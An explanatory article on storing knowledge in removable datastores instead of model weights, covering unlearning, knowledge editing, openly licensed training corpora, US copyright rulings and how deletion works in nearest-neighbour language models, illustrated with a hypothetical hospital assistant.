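# Keeping Knowledge in Removable Datastores Instead of Model Weights

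## What it means to keep knowledge outside the weights

Most language models store their knowledge in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A removable datastore is a separate collection of text or facts that a model searches while it answers, and that its operator can change without retraining the model. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained the weights on public-domain and permissively licensed text and put legally riskier text, such as copyrighted books, in a datastore from which an owner could later withdraw a single item.

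People wanted to remove information from models before removable datastores were proposed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces this interest to the European Union's data protection law, which since 2018 has let people demand that companies erase their personal data. Whether that right extends to trained models is still in dispute. Researchers have since proposed removal as a remedy for copyright and safety problems too.

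Suppose a company builds an assistant for a hospital and has three texts it would rather not train on. One is a clinical note recording that a patient, Anna Berg, is allergic to penicillin. Another is a news article, licensed for a year, reporting that a contractor skipped a safety inspection of the hospital's new wing. The last is a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus, which only vetted staff may read. The company trains its model on other text and stores these three as separate records in a datastore. When a doctor asks which antibiotic suits Berg, the system searches the datastore, finds the note and supplies it to the model. If Berg asks for her note to be erased, or the article's license expires, the company deletes the corresponding record without changing the model.

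### How a model learns, and how a datastore finds things

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "penicillin" might split into "pen", "icill" and "in". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training shows it real text and adjusts the weights so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

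$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position t, and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. A true token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 3.91 if the model gave it 0.02. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. It is easier to interpret than the loss, and lower is better. If a model gives three successive true tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time.

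The formula applies to facts and rules of grammar alike. If the company had trained the model on Berg's note, making "penicillin" more likely after her name would have changed the same weights that handle spelling, syntax and facts about other patients.

Many datastores rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, arranged so that similar texts lie close together. With only two numbers per text, Berg's note might sit at (0.9, 0.1) and the news article at (0.1, 0.9). The question "Which drugs should Anna Berg avoid?" might land at (0.8, 0.2), about 0.14 from the note and 0.99 from the article, so a nearest-neighbor search returns the note. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and comparing a question with every record soon becomes slow. An index is a data structure that avoids most of these comparisons. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*,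 for example, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion documents into a tree with four levels and sixteen branches at each fork. A search compares the question with sixteen branches at each level, so it reaches one of 65,536 groups after 64 comparisons. Such a search can occasionally choose the wrong branch and miss the nearest text.

### Why a fact is hard to take out of the weights

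If the company had trained on the note, it could not look up Berg's allergy in the weights and delete it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, show why in two models of about eight billion weights each. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and they tested which layers it needs to complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They ran the same prompt about a different person, copied the internal signals from that run into selected layers, and checked whether the answer was still "German". For most facts the model needed several layers, often with unneeded layers in between. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that could produce the same answer, so the model may still recall a fact after the layers it usually uses are disabled.

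*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts in a model's weights as distributed but partially localizable, citing earlier experiments in which recall depended disproportionately on a few components in the middle layers. This partial localization makes editing possible. Editing methods find the components that matter most for a fact and rewrite them, for example changing a model's output from "Marie Curie discovered radium" to "Marie Curie discovered krypton."

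Editing a model's weights to replace a fact may leave the old fact in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) searched three models edited with two popular methods, ROME and MEMIT, for a small set of edited weights that they could switch off to undo the edits. Switching off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the models favor the original answer again in 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search. The old fact was still there, but the edit had added a strong signal that later layers attended to instead. The edits replaced facts rather than deleting them, and the models were small by current standards, but the result suggests that a model's output is not a reliable test of whether a fact has been removed.

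Editing can also damage a model's other knowledge and abilities. In the same experiments, ROME raised the perplexity of one model, GPT-2 XL, from 17.8 to 44.5 on ordinary encyclopedia text. This damage is not inevitable, since MEMIT left that model at 17.9 and ROME barely affected one of the others. Further training carries a similar risk. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model 1,000 new facts by adjusting all of its weights, and its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89%. Although they were adding knowledge, removing it carries a similar risk because many pieces of knowledge share the same weights.

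### The retain model

To say that removal is complete, one needs a standard to compare with. The usual one is a model trained from scratch on everything except the deleted data, here called the retain model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the definition in symbols. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and R what remains. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on D and returns a changed one. It is exact if

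$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Train}(R))$$

where $\Theta_D$ is the model trained on D and $\mathcal{L}$ now means a probability distribution over models, not a loss. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data end with different weights. Since exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, most work accepts a distance below some chosen tolerance. One can measure that distance in the weights or in behavior. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) takes the behavioral version, asking that the two models respond alike to every input.

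This standard requires more than withholding answers. A model that refuses every question about Berg scores perfectly on a test that counts leaked answers, but a retain model would guess, sometimes well. Yoon and colleagues add a harder case, in which a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use. Blocking the original problems hides the solutions, but any general improvement in mathematics from that training remains, and only a comparison with the retain model would reveal it.

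Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider full retraining generally infeasible at this scale, and outside auditors usually lack the training data to attempt it. The main attraction of a datastore is that it can remove the need to retrain. If the hospital's model never trained on the note, its weights are already those of a retain model, and deleting the record should leave the whole system much as if the note had never existed.

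That argument holds only if no copy of the note slipped into the training text and no other part of the system kept something made from it. The text must also be divided before training. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CO-LMLM* that an ordinary model with a document search attached still keeps its factual knowledge in its weights. If a datastore is added after training, the operator can delete text from it, but the model may still have the same facts in its weights.

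### Three goals that come apart

People who ask for deletion may want the record to stop influencing the system's outputs, they may want the fact to be unobtainable from the system whatever its source, or they may only want a particular person to be unable to reach it. An operator can achieve one of these without another, as in the example of the hospital's records.

| What the company does | Does the record stop influencing outputs? | Is the fact unobtainable? | Is a visiting student shut out? |
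|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the news article, though the training text included a public report with the same finding | Yes | No | No |
| Blacks out the allergy in Berg's note and keeps the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Closes the protocol to the student but leaves it open to vetted staff | No | No | Yes |

The article was successfully deleted from the datastore, but the model can still say that the contractor skipped the inspection. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state with its datastore switched off, and parametric leakage occurs when that knowledge includes something meant to be stored only in the datastore. Leakage can occur even without a matching document in the training data. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data that still reveals the person's health status when a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, because the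 model infers the rest from what it learned about similar people. Even the retain model therefore guarantees only that the record has no influence on it.

Blacking out Berg's allergy is a different kind of request. Qiu and colleagues distinguish forgetting particular pieces of text from forgetting everything about an entity, which they consider much harder because facts about one thing connect to facts about others. So the "yes" in the table depends on the rest of the note. If the note also prescribes a substitute for penicillin, a reader can infer the allergy.

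The student's exclusion is also conditional, because it fails if the model's weights encode the same laboratory steps from a textbook. The company could add a filter that blocks any answer resembling the protocol. But a filter has to recognize what it blocks, so the system may need to retain information about the material it withholds, as Bogen and colleagues note. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep the protocol from the student, but not if the aim is to remove it from the system entirely.

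Even the first goal takes more than deleting a record. If the assistant had earlier condensed Berg's note into a line on a ward summary, that line would remain after the note was deleted and would still shape answers. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports this problem in assistants that remember their users, where a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the conversation it came from has been removed. It remains an open question how reliably such systems extend a deletion to everything derived from the record.

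### Learned memory layers are still weights

Several recent designs give a model a large "memory" that it searches, but unlike a datastore, this memory is part of the weights. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) replaced some of a model's ordinary layers with a table of keys and values. The model turns the current token into a query, finds the keys most similar to it, and blends the corresponding values. This is a nearest-neighbor search, but the keys and values are lists of numbers that training sets in the same way as every other weight, and no entry contains readable text. The idea goes back at least to *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), and *Memory Layers at Scale* scaled it to 128 billion memory parameters.

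Storing the table apart from the rest of the model does not help either, because its contents are still weights. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a module called Engram that uses short sequences of tokens to look up trained vectors. Engram could keep a table of 100 billion parameters in the host computer's memory, instead of on the graphics processor, and lose less than 3% in speed. Different sequences can also share a slot in the table, and according to *TF-Engram* (2026), a slot shared by unrelated phrases may end up holding a mixture of both. Clearing the slot to remove one phrase would then disturb the other.

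Each fact is spread across multiple memory slots. Lin and colleagues counted the slots shared by a question and several rewordings of its answer, and typically found 100 to 500. They found 169 for the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp*.

Learned memory does offer some control. Pouransari and colleagues assign each block of memory to a group of related documents and suggest that deleting a block could remove the data behind it. In a preliminary test, they asked a model for the atomic numbers of chemical elements while blocking the most relevant sixteenth of its memory, and accuracy fell from 70% to 20%. But the smallest blocks in that model each cover about 780,000 documents on average, so deleting a block can't withdraw just one note. The core model had also trained on all the documents, which may explain some of the remaining correct answers.

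In Feldman and colleagues' system, by contrast, each entry pairs an embedding with a span of readable text and a link to its source document. The operator can find Berg's entry, read it and delete it. A datastore counts as removable if someone can do this, regardless of where the hardware keeps the data.

A developer generally starts by deciding which text to train on and which to hold back, then chooses whether the model will consult the datastore at every word, read whole passages from it, or look up individual facts. The next step is to measure how much capability the model loses and how much of the held-back knowledge its weights contain anyway. The developer needs both measurements before judging what deleting a record achieves, tracking down the copies left in indexes, caches and backups, and deciding who may read the remaining records, including hazardous ones meant only for vetted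 users.

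## Deciding which text to train on and which to keep in the datastore

A developer has to sort its text before training begins, and wrongly training on a text is harder to fix than wrongly leaving it out. If the hospital's company puts a harmless encyclopedia article in the datastore, the model loses a little training text, and the company can add the article to its next training run. If the company trains on Anna Berg's clinical note, it can't remove the note from the model without retraining. Min and colleagues designed SILO with this difference in mind, and treated text as restricted unless its metadata clearly stated a permissive license.

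### Labeling the text

Each source needs a label for its license, one for its sensitivity and one for its hazard, because a text can pass on one count and fail on another. A court opinion may be free for anyone to copy and still describe a patient's illness. The hospital's company might sort its texts like this:

| Text | License | Sensitivity | Hazard | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal leaflet on drug safety | Public domain | None | None | Training |
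| Court opinion in a malpractice case | Public domain | Describes a patient | None | Datastore, or training after redaction |
| News article on the new wing | One-year license | Low | None | Datastore |
| Berg's clinical note | Hospital's own | Health data | None | Datastore |
| Virus protocol | Laboratory's own | None | High | Datastore, vetted staff only |

Text is in the public domain if copyright never applied to it, or if the copyright has expired or the owner has given it up. Software licenses like MIT and Apache allow almost any reuse on light conditions, such as including a copy of the license. The Creative Commons Attribution license (CC BY) requires users to credit the creator. Its variant CC BY-SA also requires anyone who adapts the work to share the result on the same terms. Other variants forbid commercial use or adaptation.

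When a document carries several license labels, the safest rule is to follow the strictest one. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) applies such a rule to 2,657 articles used to train a model. An article that mentions CC BY alongside a publisher's own terms doesn't count as permissive, and neither does one under CC BY-SA.

The developer must also choose a risk tolerance, the least permissive label it will still train on. Careful developers choose differently. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accept CC BY-SA text in *The Common Pile v0.1* because the license meets a widely used definition of open content. They note that an earlier corpus, KL3M, excluded such text and ended up with almost nothing but government documents. A developer can also use two tolerances. *Calibrated Evidence Inference* describes a private model fine-tuned on all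 the articles and a model for release fine-tuned only on the permissive ones.

### The Open License Corpus

Min and colleagues built the Open License Corpus (OLC) to train SILO. It contains 228 billion tokens from 17 sources in three classes:

- Public-domain text, mainly court opinions, along with copyright-expired books and abstracts of scientific papers.
- Text under permissive software licenses, mostly code, with some mathematics problems and online discussion.
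- Text under attribution licenses, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow.

The attribution class was awkward because nobody has settled what giving credit means for a language model. On one interpretation, every answer would need a list of the sources that contributed most to it. Min and colleagues therefore trained three models. One used public-domain text alone (31 billion tokens), the next added the software class (100 billion), and the last used all three classes. They chose the middle mix for their main experiments, which excluded Wikipedia from training.

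The full corpus is 31% smaller than the Pile, a popular training corpus with a great deal of copyrighted text. Min and colleagues considered its lopsided contents a bigger problem than its size. Law makes up 86% of the public-domain mix, and code and law together make up 86% of the middle mix. The full mix is more varied, with 31% science, 26% code and 16% Wikipedia. But it has only 2.9 billion tokens of books, against 47 billion in the Pile, and 0.2 billion tokens of news. It has no general web pages, which make up a quarter of the Pile. To reduce the imbalance, Min and colleagues repeated the scarcest kinds of text three times as often during training.

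### The cost of training on permissive text alone

Min and colleagues compared their three models, each with 1.3 billion weights, with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile with a similar amount of computing. The perplexities below are for the models without a datastore. The last row averages all 14 kinds of test text, including eight not listed here.

| Test text | Public domain | Plus software | Plus attribution | Pythia |
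|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Code | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia | 28.9 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| News | 34.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 12.0 |
| Company emails | 18.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 6.9 |
| Clinical notes | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 13.1 |
| Average of 14 | 29.1 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 |

The public-domain model beat Pythia on court opinions, the most common kind of text in its training data. On news, the middle model's perplexity was almost twice Pythia's, meaning it typically gave the true next token about half as much probability. The middle model also did worse on ten classification tests, such as judging whether a review is positive, averaging 57.0% to Pythia's 70.8%.

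To find out why some gaps were larger than others, Min and colleagues expressed each gap as a share of SILO's own perplexity:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{SILO}} - \text{perplexity}_{\text{Pythia}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{SILO}}}$$

For the middle model this gives 0.48 on news and 0.11 on code. The researchers also counted how many short word sequences in each kind of test text appeared in the most similar part of OLC. This overlap had a correlation of −0.72 with the gap, meaning SILO fell further behind on text that was less like its training data, a problem known as domain shift. Squaring the correlation gives 0.52, so overlap accounts for about half of the variation in the gap.

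The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of licensing. The public-domain model trained on 60 billion tokens, counting repeats, while the middle one trained on 250 billion, so some of the public-domain model's weakness probably comes from less training. Most of the test text also came from the Pile's own sources, which favored Pythia. The results still show which text a developer gives up by training only on permissive sources. News, emails and recent books are rarely free to use, so a datastore would have to supply them.

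### Openly licensed corpora since 2023

Developers now have much more openly licensed text to train on. The Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025, holds about eight terabytes from 30 sources, roughly nine times as much as OLC. They trained identical models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora and averaged the scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. A cleaned-up version of the Common Pile scored 40.8%, higher than OLC (37.3%) and the Pile (39.6%), which Pythia was trained on, but lower than FineWeb (43.7%), a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages.

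Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models, called Comma, with seven billion weights each. They trained the first on one trillion tokens, and it averaged 54.7% on eleven tests, compared with 53.4% for Meta's first Llama model, which had the same size and a similar amount of training. They trained the second on two trillion tokens, and it scored 57.4%, compared with 55.8% for Llama 2 and 58.8% for a model from DeepSeek.

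The Comma models had strengths and weaknesses similar to SILO's. The first Comma model easily beat Llama on coding but scored 62.6% against Llama's 76.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile covers thinly.

The amount of open text is still a limit too. After filtering, the Common Pile is 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at the conversion rate its compilers use. They reached one trillion tokens by repeating the better sources up to six times, and two trillion by repeating some up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of similar size, trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3% on the same eleven tests. That comparison mixes the effects of licensing and the amount of training, but a developer restricted to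 open text could not have trained on that many tokens without far more repetition. The supply is growing, however, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

Other groups have extended this work to smaller models and other languages. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It was the best openly licensed model of its size in the paper's tests, but it trailed the larger Comma model and models trained on riskier text. For *The German Commons*, Gienapp and Schlatt (2025) collected 155 billion tokens of openly licensed German text from 41 sources.

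*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious performance claim. It reports that a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on its 211-billion-token corpus outperformed one trained on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection of web pages. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) breaks down a similar comparison and finds that MixtureVitae caught up almost entirely because of two tests. Both reward training on text that resembles instructions, and MixtureVitae contains a lot of it. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* concludes that a corpus's license status alone doesn't predict performance, since filtering and the choice of material also matter.

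MixtureVitae also accepts more risk than the Common Pile. Nguyen and colleagues sort their sources into three tiers: explicitly open or public-domain text, code from repositories that appear permissive, and government material, some of which has no explicit license. They also include text written by other language models if those models and their source material carry permissive licenses. Kandpal and colleagues avoid such text because it is unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Model-written text is also a risk for anyone who wants removable knowledge, because a model can restate a restricted fact in new words.

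### Removing overlap between the two sides

Even accurate labels don't keep restricted knowledge out of the training text, because documents quote and repeat one another. The company might keep the news article in its datastore but train on a public report that reprints part of it. Min and colleagues describe removing duplicates within each subject area and training text that matched the test data, but neither step compared the training text with the datastore. A developer who wants deletion to work should add that comparison.

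Standard deduplication would miss the reprinted passage. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, or runs of 20 consecutive words. Suppose the report is 500 words long and quotes 60 words of the article in one block. Only 41 of the report's 481 runs, or 8.5%, lie inside the quotation, so the report stays in the training text. A better check would flag any training document that shares even one 20-gram with a restricted record, so that someone can cut the quotation. It would also flag stock phrases such as legal notices, and it would miss Berg's allergy, which takes only six words to state. To catch short facts about people, the company would also need to search for names.

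Paraphrases are harder to find, because a reworded passage may share no long run of words with the original. An embedding search can find likely candidates, but it also returns texts that merely discuss the same subject. How much a missed paraphrase matters depends on why the company restricted the original. Copyright generally protects wording rather than facts, so someone writing a public report can usually state in their own words that the contractor skipped an inspection. The company is trying to withhold the information itself in Berg's note and the virus protocol, and training on a paraphrase would put that information into the weights just as training on the original would.

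Some corpora include near-copies by design. Nguyen and colleagues removed exact repetitions within each of their sources but kept similar documents from different sources, because variety in style and subject may help a model generalize. However, one article can then remain in several versions, and someone who later asks for its removal may know about only one of them.

### Labels that turn out to be wrong

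A developer can follow its own rules and still train on restricted text, because many license labels are mistaken. OLC includes discussions from the website Hacker News. Min and colleagues listed them under the MIT license, but Kandpal and colleagues say they have no open license. The text belonged to the software class, so SILO's main model trained on it, and deleting records from the datastore can't undo that training.

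Kandpal and colleagues describe several ways that licensing errors arise. In license laundering, someone posts a protected work under an open license they had no right to grant. They found this on fan-made wikis that consisted of song lyrics or transcripts, and excluded those wikis. A license can also cover a collection but not the documents in it. FineWeb's license, for instance, applies to the compilation, while each page remains under its author's copyright. A page may also carry contradictory license statements, such as "all rights reserved" and CC BY.

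Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. Kandpal and colleagues searched web pages for Creative Commons markers, but a marker may apply only to a photograph on the page while the text remains protected. They reviewed the thousand largest sites by hand and kept 537. They admit that their checks will have missed some protected material, such as passages from copyrighted books quoted in public-domain government publications.

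Copyright status also varies by country. Project Gutenberg's books are in the public domain in the United States, but Min and colleagues warn that some remain under copyright elsewhere. A company that serves several countries could train only on books that are in the public domain in all of them and keep the rest in the datastore. It could then let the model retrieve each of those books only in countries where its copyright has expired, which would be impossible if the model had been trained on the book.

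Personal data often appears in text that is free to copy. Min and colleagues didn't filter it out of OLC, which includes millions of court decisions. Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses with placeholders in most of their sources, but this would leave a sentence about Berg's allergy intact. Nguyen and colleagues removed English Wikipedia biographies of living people, partly in case someone objected to false statements about them. This is a broader safeguard, but it wouldn't help a patient named in a court opinion. A license label doesn't show whether text contains sensitive content, so the company has to check for that separately.

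Restricted text can also influence parts of the system other than the weights. *Calibrated Evidence Inference* uses a search method that scores passages by matching words, with word counts taken from all 2,657 articles, including restricted ones. These counts reveal little because they contain no sentences, but withdrawing an article would change them slightly. Kandpal and colleagues avoided a similar problem by also building the Comma models' token vocabulary from openly licensed text.

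### Keeping a record of where text came from

When Berg asks the company to erase her note, the company may have to find several records, because developers usually cut documents into passages before storing them. Each record therefore needs an identifier for the original document, along with its source, owner, license and date of collection. The date matters because owners sometimes change their licenses. Kandpal and colleagues collected the Common Pile in late 2024 and warn that their license information may be out of date.

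The company needs the same information about its training text so that it can check whether Berg's request matches a training document before telling her that the note is gone. Some corpora don't allow this check. Kandpal and colleagues report that Common Corpus, a collection about as large as theirs, doesn't keep complete license information for each document across all its sources.

### Copyright in weights and in datastores

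Min and colleagues think a datastore would make a fair use defense more likely to succeed in the United States, because a developer using SILO can identify which records contributed to an answer and remove a record when its owner objects. Fair use allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on its market. Crediting sources and letting owners opt out aren't among these factors, so a developer would have to show how they bear on one of them, for example by reducing harm to the market.

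Min and colleagues also concede that legal risk remains. A developer may still need permission where credit isn't enough, and SILO doesn't stop the model from copying copyrighted text from the datastore into an answer. This risk is the main objection to treating a datastore as a copyright solution, since a datastore of readable passages plainly contains copies of books, while people can dispute whether a model's weights do.

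The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, addressed both model weights and retrieval databases in a pre-publication report on generative AI in May 2025. The Office expected no substantive changes to the report, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025). The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarizes the Office's position as being that weights may infringe copyright where a model produces output substantially similar to its training data. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the Office also counts copying works into a retrieval database as reproduction.

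The legal news site Mondaq quotes the U.S. Copyright Office's view that training on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose, which favors fair use. That reasoning is harder to apply to a datastore, which supplies the original passages when someone asks a question. Mondaq also says that answers built from retrieved text present clear infringement risks. Moving a book from the training text to the datastore makes it removable, but could weaken the argument that using the book without permission is transformative.

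In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. This decision and one in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month depended on the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. *Bartz* still matters for datastores because a datastore is a lasting collection of copies. The operator should be able to show that it obtained each copy lawfully, which is another reason to record where text came from.

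On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal research startup. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had developed its search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters sells through its Westlaw service. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions.

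Ross arranged its data in the opposite way to SILO. It trained on material derived from protected text and showed users passages from court opinions, which are generally in the public domain. The decision therefore supports keeping restricted text out of training, but doesn't establish that an operator may put such text in a datastore without permission. It also shows that derived material can carry legal risk, even though copyright doesn't protect facts.

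It is unclear how far the decision will reach. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to come up soon in pending AI lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling is a bad sign for AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that, as of November 5, US courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work.

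A license avoids much of this uncertainty. Min and colleagues suggest that owners could set separate terms for training and for datastores, and might allow more in a datastore because they can withdraw their work later. They also imagine paying owners whenever their records contribute to an answer. To use the news article about the hospital's new wing, the company would need terms that let it copy the article into its datastore and show passages to users until the license expires.

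## Nearest-neighbour models that consult the datastore at every word

One way for the model to use the text the company held back is the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which searches the datastore before predicting each token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced it in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). It works with an already trained model and doesn't change the weights. It also makes deletion unusually easy to study, because researchers can calculate how much a single record contributed to a prediction.

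Nearest-neighbour models grew out of cache models, which saved a model's internal states from earlier in the document it was processing, so that a rare name became easier to predict the second time it appeared. One version from 2017 searched everything the model had processed so far. Khandelwal and colleagues saved the training text instead, which let the model draw on examples from other documents.

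### Building the datastore

To build the datastore, the operator runs the trained model over the corpus once. At every position, the model computes an embedding of the text so far to predict the next token. The operator saves this embedding as a record's key and the token that actually came next as its value. One record from the sentence "Anna Berg is allergic to penicillin" has a key representing "Anna Berg is allergic to" and the value "penicillin".

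A note of 300 tokens therefore becomes about 300 records, and the company must delete all of them if Berg asks it to erase her note. A key is a list of numbers, so staff can find these records only by the document identifier stored with each one.

Any of the several embeddings a model computes at each position could serve as the datastore key. Khandelwal and colleagues got the best results from the input to the last layer's feed-forward network. With those keys, they measured a perplexity of 16.06 on their validation text, compared with 17.07 when they used the model's final output. They suggest that the final output is more specialised for predicting the next token, while the earlier state represents the context better.

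Each key also depends on the text that came before it. In the main experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues gave the model at least 1,536 tokens of preceding text for every record. If the company ran its patients' notes through the model as one stream, the first keys from one patient's note would partly reflect the previous patient's note. Deleting the previous note would not remove that trace, so the company should encode each note separately.

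### From neighbors to a probability

When a doctor asks a question, the same model encodes the text so far, including any words of the answer it has already produced. The system then finds the k records with the nearest keys, where k is often 1,000 or more. It usually measures distance by subtracting one list of numbers from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. A softmax turns these distances into probabilities:

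$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d_i/\tau}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to neighbor i and $v_i$ is its token. The denominator sums over all k neighbors, and the numerator sums only over those whose token is y. The weights of neighbors with the same token therefore add up, and a token that no neighbor holds gets zero probability. The temperature τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Khandelwal and colleagues in effect used a temperature of 1.

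The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own:

$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

The operator chooses λ, the weight given to the datastore, by trying different values on sample text. At 0 the system uses only the model's own prediction, and at 1 it uses only the datastore's. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the datastore held the model's own training text, and 0.65 when it held a kind of text the model hadn't trained on.

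### What happens when a record is deleted

Suppose the text so far is "Anna Berg is allergic to" and "penicillin" is one token. The model never trained on Berg's note and gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.02. The datastore contains three records at distances 1, 2 and 3, λ is 0.3 and τ is 1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so the records receive 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the weight.

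If only the nearest record holds "penicillin", the word's probability is 0.3 × 0.665 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.21. Once the company deletes that record, the datastore adds nothing to the word's probability, which drops to 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. This is lower than the model's own 0.02 because the two remaining records hold other words and now share all the datastore's weight. The deletion is exact in the sense that a system with the same settings and index that had never stored the record would also give 0.014.

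The result is different if the second record also holds "penicillin", perhaps because a ward summary repeats the allergy.

| Records holding "penicillin" | Datastore's probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest only | 0.665 | 0.21 |
| None, after deleting the nearest | 0 | 0.014 |
| Nearest and second | 0.910 | 0.29 |
| Second only, after deleting the nearest | 0.731 | 0.23 |

Deleting the most influential record now lowers the probability by less than a fifth. The softmax redistributes the deleted record's weight among the remaining neighbors, and most of it goes to the ward summary. In a full-sized datastore, the search would also bring in the next-nearest record to keep the number of neighbors at k.

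The second record could instead come from a note about another patient with a penicillin allergy, with a similar key and the same value. The final probability would still be 0.23, although the datastore no longer held anything about Berg's allergy. A high probability after deletion is therefore a reason to inspect the remaining neighbors, but it doesn't prove that a copy of the note survives.

This kind of overlap occurs in real datastores. In one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, the text ends with "Bizet's" and the next word is "Carmen". The datastore gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624, and the most influential record, a sentence about Mahler's work at an opera house, supplied 0.356 of it. Deleting that record and rescaling the other records' weights would still leave "Carmen" at about 0.42.

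Predictions from a datastore are often much more lopsided than this. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) built a datastore from part of Wikipedia and found that it gave a single token at least 95% of the probability at 87% of positions. The language model alone was that confident at only 22%. Operators often keep λ small partly because a very confident datastore can outweigh a correct prediction from the language model. A higher temperature spreads out the probability, but also gives more weight to distant and less relevant records.

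### Can a datastore replace training?

Khandelwal and colleagues first tested the method on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens. Their model had 247 million weights and had already trained on the same articles. Adding the datastore lowered the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the datastore contained no new text. Deleting a record from this datastore wouldn't remove the knowledge, because the model had also trained on the article.

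Two of their other experiments are closer to what the hospital's company wants. In the first, the new text resembled the training text. They trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of about three billion, most of which it had never trained on. The datastore lowered its perplexity from 19.59 to 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all three billion tokens. In the second, the new text was different. They took a model trained on Wikipedia and tested it on books, and a datastore of books lowered its perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47. A model trained on the books scored 11.89, so the datastore closed about 63% of the gap.

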